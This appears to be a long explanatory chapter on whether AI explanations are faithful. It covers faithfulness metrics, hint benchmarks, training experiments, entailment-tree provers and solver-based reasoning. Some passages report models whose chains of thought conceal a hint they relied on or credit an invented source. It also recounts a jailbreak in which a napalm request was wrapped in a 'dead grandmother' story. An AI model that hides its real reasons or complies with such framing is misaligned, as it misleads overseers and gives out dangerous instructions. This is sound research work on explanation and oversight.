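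Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, and found that they didn't clearly help any of five observers predict the models' behaviour. After the researchers trained the models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the February result because the tasks were different. A patient's record has a short list of features, and a model can name the ones that usually matter. A long prompt contains far more possible causes, and the researchers had selected surprising behaviour. Their observers also saw the model's full response even without the explanation, so an explanation had less to add.

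## Whether the faithfulness tests measure faithfulness

The faithfulness tests often disagree with one another, and researchers can't check which is right without already knowing the process behind an output, which is what the tests are meant to reveal. In an example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022), four methods highlighted words in the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's highlight last, but a test that measures how many of the top-ranked words a tester must remove before the model's label changes ranked it first.

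Researchers could try the tests on cases they have built so that they already know which explanation is faithful.

### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues call a test's success on such cases its diagnosticity. Let *F* be a faithfulness metric (the score that a test gives), and let *u* and *v* be two explanations of the same output:

diagnosticity = P(*F* scores *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

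A metric that always scores the more faithful explanation higher has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that picks at random has 0.5.

Estimating this probability requires pairs in which *u* is more faithful than *v*, and Chan and colleagues admit that this is a paradox while people still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. They instead use pairs in which *u* is very likely to be more faithful, taking a highlight from an established method as *u* and giving every word a random score for *v*. They prove that if *u* is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. If that probability is above 95%, for instance, the error is below 0.05.

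Of six metrics for highlights, sufficiency and comprehensiveness best combined high diagnosticity with low computation. Metrics based only on whether the label changed did worst. The comparison favored the top two, though, because some of the supposedly faithful highlights came from methods that, like these metrics, remove words and record the effect. It is also uncertain whether ε is small, because Basu and Chakraborty later found settings where highlights from attention or gradients did worse than random words.

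### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Random scores make a reasonable unfaithful highlight, but random text does not make a believable explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead edits facts in a model. It edits one copy to give Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to give London. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

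The metric scores both explanations on the same edited model:

diagnosticity = number of pairs where *F*(matching explanation) > *F*(other explanation) / number of pairs

This experiment recreates the case of the two loan models. Both explanations are false, and a reader who doesn't know about the edits has little reason to find one more convincing than the other. A metric that rewards only correct or plausible text should therefore do no better than chance.

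Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this principle:

| Task | Example question | One copy's reason | The other copy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | Both are capitals | Both are cities in their countries |
| Counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | The grape and the kiwifruit | The countertop and the kiwifruit |
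| Several steps | Do more people today descend from Genghis Khan than from Julius Caesar? | Khan had seven children, Caesar three | Khan had eleven children, Caesar three |

The main experiments edited the models by putting the new fact into the prompt, with an instruction to use it. They also used explanations supplied by the researchers, because a model's own explanation might not mention the fact that distinguishes the two copies.

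They tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Six are described in earlier sections: inserting random words, simulatability, and Lanham and colleagues' four alterations of a chain of thought. The seventh, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation. The more similar the two patterns are, the higher the score.

### Scores near chance and far below it

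The table shows the diagnosticity of the five metrics for chains of thought on three of the tasks.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
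| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

On the fourth task, which has only 200 questions, no metric was significantly better than chance. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, significantly beating chance in five of the eight combinations of task and model. But its best score was 0.609, so even then it failed to favour the faithful explanation in about four pairs out of ten.

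The very low scores matter as much as those near 0.5. The filler metric's score of 0.266 with Gemma on the counting task comes from 1,000 questions, so the metric must have systematically scored the wrong explanation higher. On facts, the same metric did well with Qwen (0.824) and badly with Gemma (0.280). It scored only 0.299 on facts when Zaman and Srivastava used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions. Checking the filler test on one of these models would therefore have given a researcher no basis for trusting it on another.

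The extreme CC-SHAP scores on analogies may have a simpler cause. In that task, the faithful explanation always says that the places are cities, and the unfaithful one always says that they are capitals. Researchers can't run the reverse comparison, because a copy that treats Paris as a capital also treats it as a city, so both sentences fit. A metric that tended to score one wording higher would therefore land far above or below 0.5 without detecting anything about the model's reasons. In the Paris example, researchers could cancel out this bias by scoring both sentences on both copies.

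The other two metrics in the study scored close to zero. Simulatability never exceeded 0.077, and inserting words scored 0.000 throughout. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and these metrics produce only two or three different scores, so a result near zero doesn't necessarily mean a metric did worse than guessing. Suppose a yes-or-no test gives both explanations the same result in 90 of 100 pairs and favours the right one in eight of the other ten. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, although it was right in 80% of the pairs it distinguished. With half a point for each tie, it would score 0.53.

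Ties also complicate one of Zaman and Srivastava's main findings, that graded scores are more diagnostic than yes-or-no verdicts. They compared graded and yes-or-no versions of four metrics with Qwen, and the graded version was more diagnostic on every task. For the filler metric on the fact-checking task, diagnosticity rose from 0.008 to 0.824, so the size of the change in probability clearly contained information that the verdict lacked. For the added-mistakes metric, it rose from 0.074 to 0.493, which is about what one would get by breaking the ties at random.

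### Whether the edits change the reasoning

The method depends on each edited copy using its new fact. Zaman and Srivastava check this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. If an edit has worked, the matching explanation should have lower perplexity than the other one. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradicted very well-known facts.

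Failed edits can make a good metric score poorly. Suppose a metric picks the faithful explanation 80% of the time, but 40% of the pairs are mislabeled. Its measured diagnosticity would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The results for analogies are therefore weak evidence about the metrics.

Perplexity is also an indirect check. When the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, a sentence repeating this will have lower perplexity whether or not the model used the fact to answer. The fact-checking edits are still the most credible of the four, and fact-checking is the task where the filler test gave opposite results for the two models.

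Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment on Qwen with MEMIT, a technique that edits facts in the weights instead of the prompt, and separately with explanations that the model wrote itself. Both changes lowered the study's best results on the fact-checking task. The filler test fell from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT and to 0.475 with the model's own explanations, and early answering also fell to about 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava report correlations of at least 0.90 with the original scores in both cases and conclude that these choices make little difference. But the correlations are high mainly because simulatability and word insertion stayed near zero in every version. Without those two metrics, the published scores for the fact-checking task give correlations of about −0.4.

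Early answering and filler measure whether the answer depends on the text of the reasoning. A model edited to treat Berlin as the capital might still rely on a sentence about London if a researcher puts that sentence into its chain of thought. The test would then correctly detect that the text mattered, but the benchmark would count this as a mistake. Low diagnosticity shows that a metric can't identify the explanation that matches the edited fact, but it may still measure whether the answer depends on the text.

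The ranking also changed before publication. These scores come from a preprint, in which paraphrasing was the most reliable. According to the abstract of the published version, from November 2025, filler performed best overall, and graded metrics can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. The type of filler may partly explain the change. The preprint replaced every character of the reasoning with dots, and Zaman and Srivastava write in their later paper that fillers without repetition give more reliable measurements.

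### Wrong answers that reveal a hint

Researchers can avoid editing a model if its answer already reveals something about how the model reached it. BonaFide, a benchmark from *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), includes a set of chains of thought with such answers. Wang and colleagues, who used that set to test VERITAS, explain that each question comes with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer, and that the set keeps only chains that end in that answer. A chain counts as faithful if it states that the model relied on the hint, and as unfaithful if it omits the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source.

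The final answer is good evidence that the hint had an effect, although a model may sometimes reach the hinted answer for other reasons, as in Young's experiment. The label also covers only the hint's influence, so a chain of thought that mentions using the hint could still misdescribe everything else.

Wang and colleagues used a set of 1,016 chains from ten models, 889 of them unfaithful. Early answering had a balanced accuracy of 0.537 with Qwen3 and 0.522 with Llama 3.1, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, because early answering detects only whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and an answer can depend on reasoning that conceals the hint. Wang and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3 and Llama instead of the models that had written the chains, so the result may understate how well early answering works on a model's own reasoning.

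### Training on one test and measuring the others

Even without known cases, researchers can ask whether different tests respond to the same property. If they do, training a model to score better on one test should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a procedure they call FaithMATE.

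They sample several chains of thought for each question, score them with one metric, and pick out the chains with the highest and lowest scores. They then train the model either to imitate the best chains or to favour the best over the worst. Finally, they measure the trained model with every metric. If *f*ᵢ is the metric used for training and *f*ⱼ is another metric, the transfer from one to the other is:

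transfer(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) = *f*ⱼ after training on *f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ before training

The experiments cover three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA. The metrics are the four text alterations, CC-SHAP, and Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. CC-SHAP was too slow to use for training. For unlearning, Sun and colleagues train on the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, so a chain with two such steps out of five scores 0.4 instead of just passing. They left out hint tests because the results depend too much on how one decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

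| Trained on | Measured with | Share of cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| An alteration of the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Alterations of the text and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| An alteration of the text | A different alteration of the text | 96 of 144 |

If training on one metric changed the others at random, they would improve in about half of cases. All three shares are higher than that, so the metrics seem to have something in common. Oddly, training on one of the four metrics that alter the text improved the other three less reliably than it improved unlearning, which changes the model's weights.

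Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the better training target because its benefits are more consistent. The counts are 83% in one direction and 85% in the other, which hardly supports a difference between the two. Their case rests more on the size of the gains. Training on filler raised the unlearning score on OpenBookQA by 0.040, 83% of the gain from training on unlearning itself, while training on added mistakes raised it by only 0.010. All of these gains are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

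The scores for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA show that the training target and the result can be only loosely related. A higher score counts as more faithful on the first three metrics, but the ideal score for paraphrasing is 0, because rewording should not change the answer.

| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistakes | Filler | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
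| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on filler improved early answering more than training on early answering did, which makes sense because both tests remove reasoning. But training on early answering also improved paraphrasing more than training on paraphrasing did, for no obvious reason. Some of these differences are probably noise.

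Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases across models, question sets and training methods. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two metrics may conflict, because paraphrasing rewards a model for keeping its answer and the other alterations reward it for changing it. Eight or more worse scores out of 12 would happen about 19% of the time by chance. This result is weak by itself, but a further experiment supports it. When they combined the weight changes from two trained Llama models, scores on the other three metrics rose sharply, to as much as 0.380 for filler. The paraphrasing score was worse than the untrained model's in all six combinations, including the three that contained a model trained on paraphrasing.

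Sun and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a single quantity and that these metrics capture different parts of it. The failures of transfer fit that conclusion, but two noisy measurements of one quantity would not always move together either. A conflict between the paraphrasing and added-mistakes tests also doesn't rule out a common property, because a model that followed the meaning of its reasoning and ignored the wording would do well on both.

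The successes are ambiguous too, because several metrics might have risen together simply because the models became better at the task. On OpenBookQA, every trained model also answered more questions correctly, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points depending on the training method. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen chains would show how much of the improvement comes from selecting chains by faithfulness.

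The changes in the written reasoning also leave room for doubt. When asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B originally chose a spa trip but wrote that a spa's benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it connected the spa trip to a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. The new reasoning is more plausible because it supports the answer, but the example doesn't show whether it is a better account of how the model chose. Sun and colleagues measured whether the metrics agree under training. Metrics that share the same error can still agree, and the study does not claim to have validated any of them.

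### Reporting a faithfulness result

A faithfulness score means little without a description of the intervention behind it, because the same name can refer to different tests. For early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn, Zaman and Srivastava remove a third of it, and Sun and colleagues cut it before it reaches the answer. In scoring, Zaman and Srivastava count any change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness, while Sun and colleagues count only a fall, so a rise of 0.2 raises a chain's score in one study and lowers it in the other. A report should also name the exact model, because the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B behaved so differently.

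Readers also need a chance baseline that suits the metric. For highlights, this could be the score for the same number of random words. For diagnosticity, 0.5 is the right baseline only if ties are impossible or count as half, so researchers who use a yes-or-no metric should report the number of ties. Researchers who train a model should compare it with one that had the same amount of training on randomly selected examples.

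A second metric helps most if it intervenes in a different way. Filler and early answering are so similar that agreement between them adds little, whereas unlearning changes the weights and could expose a problem that the other two share. The choice of intervention can also change which model appears more faithful. Among chains that had failed the hint test, Zaman and Srivastava found that Gemma 3 4B did relatively well when they replaced the reasoning with dots and relatively badly when they unlearned its steps, while two Llama models showed the opposite pattern. Sun likewise argues that no single metric is enough for every task and application.

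Finally, a claim about faithfulness should cover only what the test measured. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.155 on the filler test with OpenBookQA. This shows that replacing the model's reasoning with filler lowered the probability of its original answer by an average of about 15 percentage points on those questions. It doesn't show that 15% of the reasoning is faithful, or that the stated reasons were the model's reasons. The result also doesn't apply to open-ended writing, where there is no fixed set of answers whose probabilities a tester could compare.

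## Step-by-step proofs and the answers they support

Since faithfulness is hard to test, some researchers have tried to build systems that can't answer without using their explanations. Many of these systems explain an answer with a proof. One kind of proof, called an entailment tree, is written in ordinary sentences, and each conclusion is supposed to follow from the sentences below it. A reader can check the steps to find out whether the answer follows from the facts, but not whether the system used the proof to choose the answer.

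### A small proof

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) give an example in *Entailer*. The question asks whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup or a paper plate. The proof for the belt buckle has two steps:

1. Metal is sometimes magnetic, and a belt buckle is made of metal. Therefore a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic.
2. A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic, and a magnet will stick to magnetic metals. Therefore a magnet will stick to a belt buckle.

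The three facts the proof starts from are its leaves. The sentence about the buckle being magnetic is an intermediate conclusion, and the answer is the root.

A step in an entailment tree usually counts as valid if a person would typically infer its conclusion, so validity depends partly on what people find convincing. A step concluding that a magnet will attract a buckle can meet this standard even though the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since the buckle could be brass, which magnets don't attract.

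### Scoring a tree against a human one

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 human-written trees for school science questions. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. They trained a language model to write such trees and compared its output with the human trees on four measures:

- Leaves: the F1 score for the facts used.
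- Steps: the F1 score for the steps, where a step counts only if it combines exactly the same sentences as a step in the human tree.
- Intermediate conclusions: the F1 score for these sentences, where a sentence counts if its BLEURT similarity to the human version is above 0.28.
- Whole tree: 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the proof about the buckle is the human-written tree. One generated tree replaces the fact about magnets with "A buckle fastens a belt". Another derives the answer from all three original facts in a single step.

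| Generated tree | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong third fact | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| All three facts in one step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single-step tree gets three zeros although it is as valid as the human one. Dalvi and colleagues found the same problem. When the model received only the facts it needed, about 35% of its trees matched the human tree completely, but human judges considered 58% of a sample of 50 correct. Complete matches fell to 25.6% when 15 to 20 irrelevant facts were added, and to 2.9% when the system had to find the facts in a large collection.

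These scores measure how closely a tree resembles one that a person wrote, and the 58% is a judgement of correctness. Neither measures faithfulness, because the model received the correct answer in its input, so the tree does not explain an answer that a model chose. *METGEN* (2022), a later tree generator, also searches for a proof of a statement it is given.

A tree can contradict the answer it is supposed to prove. In one case, the question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the supplied answer was no. The model selected the right facts but concluded that a person outside could see the person in the dark room. This error couldn't change the answer, which was fixed before the model wrote anything.

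Rating the steps separately doesn't help either. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for labelling each step of a chain of thought as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. The labeller sees the question, the correct answer, the model's answer and the reasoning. "Uncertain" is for steps whose faithfulness can't be determined from the text. That would include most valid steps, since a valid step may or may not have influenced the answer. But the prompt also requires an overall yes-or-no verdict.

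### Proofs for rival answers

A system could always pick the first option and then use a tree generator to justify it. For the magnet question, the first option is the belt buckle, so the system could display the two-step proof above. Every step would be as good as before, but the proof would be a post-hoc rationalization.

Changing a premise would show that this system does not rely on its proof. If a tester added that the buckle was plastic, the system would still pick the buckle. A system that relied on the proof should usually change its answer, although it might not if it found another proof, such as one about a steel pin in the buckle.

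A tester can also ask for proofs of the other options. Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of their generator to write proofs for 3,939 wrong answers, as training examples of bad reasoning. In one proof, a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. If a generator can write a proof for any answer, the existence of a proof is not evidence of why a system chose that answer.

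Most readers would reject the proof about the rabbit, but rival proofs can be much closer in quality. When asked what can be used to make a telescope, Entailer chose a mailing tube over glass and two other options. Its proof was that a telescope is made of a tube and a mailing tube is a kind of tube. An equally good argument is that a telescope needs lenses and lenses are made of glass. Entailer's proof supports its answer but doesn't explain why it chose the tube over glass.

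If the rival proofs are clearly worse, the result is harder to interpret, because true statements are generally easier to prove than false ones. The system may have compared proofs, or it may have had the answer already.

### A correlation between good graphs and right answers

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Think about it!*, instead inferred faithfulness from a correlation. Their system, CURIOUS, classifies new information as strengthening or weakening a conclusion. For example, a glass that fell probably broke, but learning that it fell on a pillow weakens that conclusion. CURIOUS first generates a graph of how the events influence each other. A component called a gate then sets how much weight the graph and the question each receive.

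When CURIOUS answered correctly, 82% of the graphs were correct, compared with 42% when it answered wrongly. Madaan and colleagues concluded that the system uses both the graph and the question, and is therefore faithful to its graphs.

The difficulty of the questions could produce the same correlation. Suppose a system ignores its graphs completely and gets these invented results:

| Questions | Number | Correct graphs | Right answers |
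|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 200 | 25% | 40% |

If graphs and answers are independent within each row, the system gives 760 + 80 = 840 right answers, and 684 + 20 = 704 (84%) of their graphs are correct. It gives 160 wrong answers, and 36 + 30 = 66 (41%) of their graphs are correct. These percentages are almost the same as those for CURIOUS, although no graph affected any answer.

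The error analysis in the same paper also weakens the conclusion. The 42% comes from 50 cases in which CURIOUS failed, and where the graph was correct, the gate mostly did not use it.

An experiment that changed the graphs provides better evidence. CURIOUS has a component that repairs faulty graphs, and without it accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.5% on one dataset and from 85.6% to 83.8% on another. On the third, the drop was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. The graphs therefore seem to affect some answers, but average accuracy can't show which ones. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the graph for each question and see whether the answer changed.

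### Choosing the answer with the best proof

Entailer connects proofs to answers by making the proofs compete. It turns each option into a statement, searches for a proof of each statement, and chooses the option whose proof scores highest. A single language model proposes the premises, scores how likely each sentence is to be true, and scores whether the premises entail the conclusion. For a conclusion *H* with premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

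proof score of *H* = *s*(*p*₁) × … × *s*(*p*ₙ) × *e*

Here *e* is the entailment score. The score *s* of a premise is the higher of the model's direct score for that premise and the score of the best proof the model can find for it.

Suppose the model gives "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" a direct score of 0.80. It then finds a proof from two facts that score 0.97 and 0.96, with an entailment score of 0.95. The product is 0.88, so the proof replaces the direct score. If the fact about magnets scores 0.98 and the last step 0.95, the whole proof scores 0.88 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.82. Entailer answers "a belt buckle" if the best proofs for the table, the cup and the plate all score lower. (These scores are invented.)

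The comparison of proof scores therefore determines the answer by design. Choosing answers this way didn't reduce accuracy, which was 75.2% and 75.4% on two sets of science questions, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% when the same model scored the options directly. But it was slow, taking about six minutes per question for proofs of up to three levels.

Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that used either the direct answer or the proof, whichever had higher confidence. In 16.8% of cases on one set and 14.2% on the other, its answer was not the one with the best proof. This version lost the guarantee, but someone reading the proofs could not have known.

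The Entailer paper defines a proof as faithful if the answer follows from it. But a system that always picks the first option could show an equally valid proof, so meeting this definition doesn't by itself make a proof faithful to the process behind the answer. Entailer's advantage over such a system comes from its rule for choosing answers. Six annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of an earlier system's explanations, but their ratings can't measure how Entailer chose its answers.

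The proof doesn't show why the model gave a fact a score of 0.97 instead of 0.60, or why it proposed those premises and not others. A user who sees only the winning proof also misses the comparison that decided the answer. If the proof for the mailing tube scored 0.91 and one for glass scored 0.90, the model would have chosen the tube because of that 0.01 difference.

A proof can also depend on the model's direct answer. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct answer was right. In 20% of these cases, one premise nearly repeated the conclusion. Scoring such a premise is little more than asking for the direct answer in different words, so the proof adds almost nothing to the explanation.

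### Hiding the question from part of the system

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, instead restrict the input to each part of the system. In their Selection-Inference design, a Selection model reads the question and chooses facts from a supplied list by number, so it cannot invent any. An Inference model receives only the chosen facts and writes a conclusion, which is added to the list for the next round. A model called the halter decides when to stop and, for multiple-choice questions, picks the option closest to the last conclusion without being given the question again.

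The Inference model is designed so that it can't work out the answer from the question and then write a conclusion to match. Creswell and Shanahan saw this behavior in EntailmentWriter, the tree generator by Dalvi and colleagues, when they extended it to answer questions. Its last conclusion often helped answer the question but didn't follow from the facts it had selected.

They tested how much three systems depend on the supplied information. For science questions, they replaced the relevant facts with facts from another question. For true-or-false puzzles, they kept the rules but removed the facts the rules apply to. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

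| System | Science, right facts | Science, unrelated facts | Puzzles, complete | Puzzles, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| One model writes proof, then answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter with answers | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude from the puzzles that only Selection-Inference reliably uses its reasoning. The comparison is hard to interpret because guessing would score about 25% on science questions with four options and 50% on the puzzles. The scores of 30.0% and 23.0% may therefore be mostly luck, and Selection-Inference scores below chance because it can answer "unknown". EntailmentWriter did hardly better than guessing on the complete puzzles, so its accuracy could not fall much. The clearest sign of a shortcut is the single model's 61.2% on puzzles without the necessary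 facts.

Selection-Inference may have used a shortcut too. It answered "unknown" to 69.7% of the incomplete puzzles and got 29.5% right. If both figures cover the same puzzles, it was right about 97% of the time when it did answer, even though a valid proof was impossible. Some other cue must have revealed those answers. The Selection model receives the question, so it may have passed on a rule whose conclusion happened to match it.

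The main thing this design leaves unexplained is the choice of facts. Like the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the Selection model could reach an answer first and then pick facts that lead to it. The full system also generates several lines of reasoning and keeps those that another model scores highest, a choice the proof doesn't explain either. This step raised accuracy on the science questions to 83.2%. Individual conclusions may also be invalid, since the Inference model may write nonsense if it receives two unrelated facts.

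### Letting a solver work out the answer

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) split the task between a language model and a solver. The model translates the question into a chain of reasoning in a formal language, such as a short computer program. The solver, which is ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input, then computes the answer from that chain. They claim that this guarantees a faithful explanation of the final answer.

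*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) gives an example of such a translation with invented words. "Every dumpus is not red" becomes a rule that if *x* is a dumpus, then "*x* is red" is false. "Stella is a dumpus" becomes a fact. The solver can derive from the rule and the fact that Stella is not red.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design, describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful if the translation is correct. That condition confuses faithfulness with correctness. The same puzzle states that tumpuses are red, so if the model mistakenly made Stella a tumpus, the solver would conclude that she is red. The program would be wrong about the puzzle, but it would still show exactly how the solver reached its answer, and a reader could use it to find the mistake.

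The program does not explain why the model wrote it. A lender's model with a bias like loan model B's could write an unusually strict debt limit into the program whenever an applicant came from certain postcodes. The solver would then refuse the applicant because her debts exceeded the limit, and the program would describe the solver's work exactly without mentioning her postcode.

Agarwal and colleagues object that the design is only superficially faithful, because the solver reflects criteria based on what people find plausible. This doesn't refute the claim about the last stage. People also design calculators according to rules they accept, and those rules still describe how a calculator gets its results. The objection is stronger against presenting the program as an account of the language model's own reasoning, because the formal language forces the model to write steps that people will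 recognize as logical, whatever led it to write them.

Recent solver systems still depend on translation. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes its output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment of values. A language model writes the solver's code and revises it after each error message. This can repair code that doesn't run, but code that misstates the question may run without error and produce a rigorous proof for a different problem from the user's. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that the model may mistranslate and relaxes the logical constraints to cope with such mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that translation can lose information the solver needs, which may make a problem unsolvable.

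One remedy is to translate the question several times and take the most common answer, as a system called LINC does. This may improve accuracy, but it complicates the explanation. If six of ten translations lead to "true", the answer comes from the vote, and the six may give different reasons why the statement is true. Showing the user only one of the six would leave out the other five and the four that did not lead to "true".

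Researchers could test the translation the way they test other written explanations. For instance, they could add a suggested answer to the question and check whether the model writes a different program that produces that answer.

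## Which criterion each use requires

What an explanation must provide depends on how the reader will use it. A valid proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, but someone who wants to know why Entailer chose a mailing tube over glass also needs to know how the competing proofs scored.

Agarwal and colleagues sort the requirements by field, on a scale from healthcare, finance and law, where explanations must be faithful, to education, storytelling and other creative work, where they should be plausible. But readers in the same hospital can need different things. A medical student learning to calculate doses needs a correct and clear method, and a nurse checking one dose needs arithmetic she can repeat. An engineer investigating why the software recommended ten times the right dose needs to know what the software did. The table therefore sorts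 the requirements by use.

| What the reader will do | What the explanation must be | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair a fault in a model | Faithful about the cause of the error | The developer repairs something else |
| Audit a model for bias | Faithful, especially about influences that people would object to | A biased model passes |
| Contest a decision | Faithful and understandable | The person disputes a factor that made no difference |
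| Rely on a prediction they can't check | Faithful | They trust a prediction that rests on an irrelevant pattern |
| Learn a subject | Correct and clear | They learn a wrong method, or nothing |
| Check an answer | Made of steps they can verify | They accept a wrong answer because the reasons sound good |
| Persuade somebody else | Plausible | The audience isn't convinced |

### Finding faults and auditing for bias

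A model can make an error because it relied on the wrong words or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these errors need different fixes and that a highlight could show a developer which kind occurred.

An unfaithful highlight can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. In one film-review example, the model wrongly labels a favourable review negative because of the word "Iran" but highlights only "disappointed". A developer might respond by adding training examples of favourable reviews that express some disappointment. The model could still mislabel favourable reviews that contain "Iran".

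Jacovi and Goldberg suppose that this system learned to highlight words by imitating people. People tend not to give a country as their reason for disliking a film, so training would have rewarded the system for marking a different word. The same could happen with any bias that people would be embarrassed to admit. Training on human explanations may therefore hide the biases an auditor is looking for.

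An auditor who reads many explanations can cope with frequent omissions better than a person who receives only one explanation. Suppose a lender's model refuses 50 applicants because of their postcodes, and each explanation has a 2% chance of mentioning this. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If each explanation had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be over 99%. One such explanation is enough to start an investigation, although most of the 50 applicants still wouldn't know why the lender had refused them. The calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. If the model has learned never to mention postcodes, reading more explanations won't help, and the auditor will have to change the postcodes and see whether the decisions change.

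Developers who monitor a model's chain of thought for misconduct need it to be faithful about the misconduct, even if it leaves out much else.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a security risk, using GPT-3.5, an old model. The model refused to give instructions for making napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. A developer might infer that it would refuse any request containing those words. But it complied when the user put the request into a story about a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. They conclude that the model hadn't based its refusal on the chemical. Two outputs can't establish that, because the word may have caused the refusal in the short prompt and the story may have outweighed it in the long one. In either case, the model's explanation would have made the developer too confident that it would refuse such requests.

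### A prediction that a doctor can't check

Agarwal and colleagues' main example is a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy after training on old medical records. The model's explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which Agarwal and colleagues treat as medically relevant, but the prediction depends on something like the number of days since the patient's last visit. A doctor who finds the stated reasons sensible may accept the prediction without looking further.

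To see how this could happen, suppose that patients with epilepsy used to return to this hospital every few weeks for check-ups. A recent visit would then be common among patients with the diagnosis. A new patient came in nine days ago with a sprained wrist, and the model gives these predictions (all of the figures are invented):

| Record the model receives | Predicted risk of epilepsy |
|---|---|
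| The real record | 80% |
| The same record with typical blood values | 79% |
| The same record with the last visit 400 days ago | 15% |

The doctor looks up the blood values and finds that the model reported them correctly. Her check concerns the patient, not the model, so it can't reveal the problem. The opposite error could do more harm, since a patient who has seizures but hasn't seen a doctor for a year might get a low score.

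A faithful explanation would have shown that the model used the visit nine days ago. Because the doctor would have found this absurd, she would have known to disregard the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about recommendations that surprise a clinician. With a faithful explanation, the clinician can judge whether the factors behind the recommendation make medical sense.

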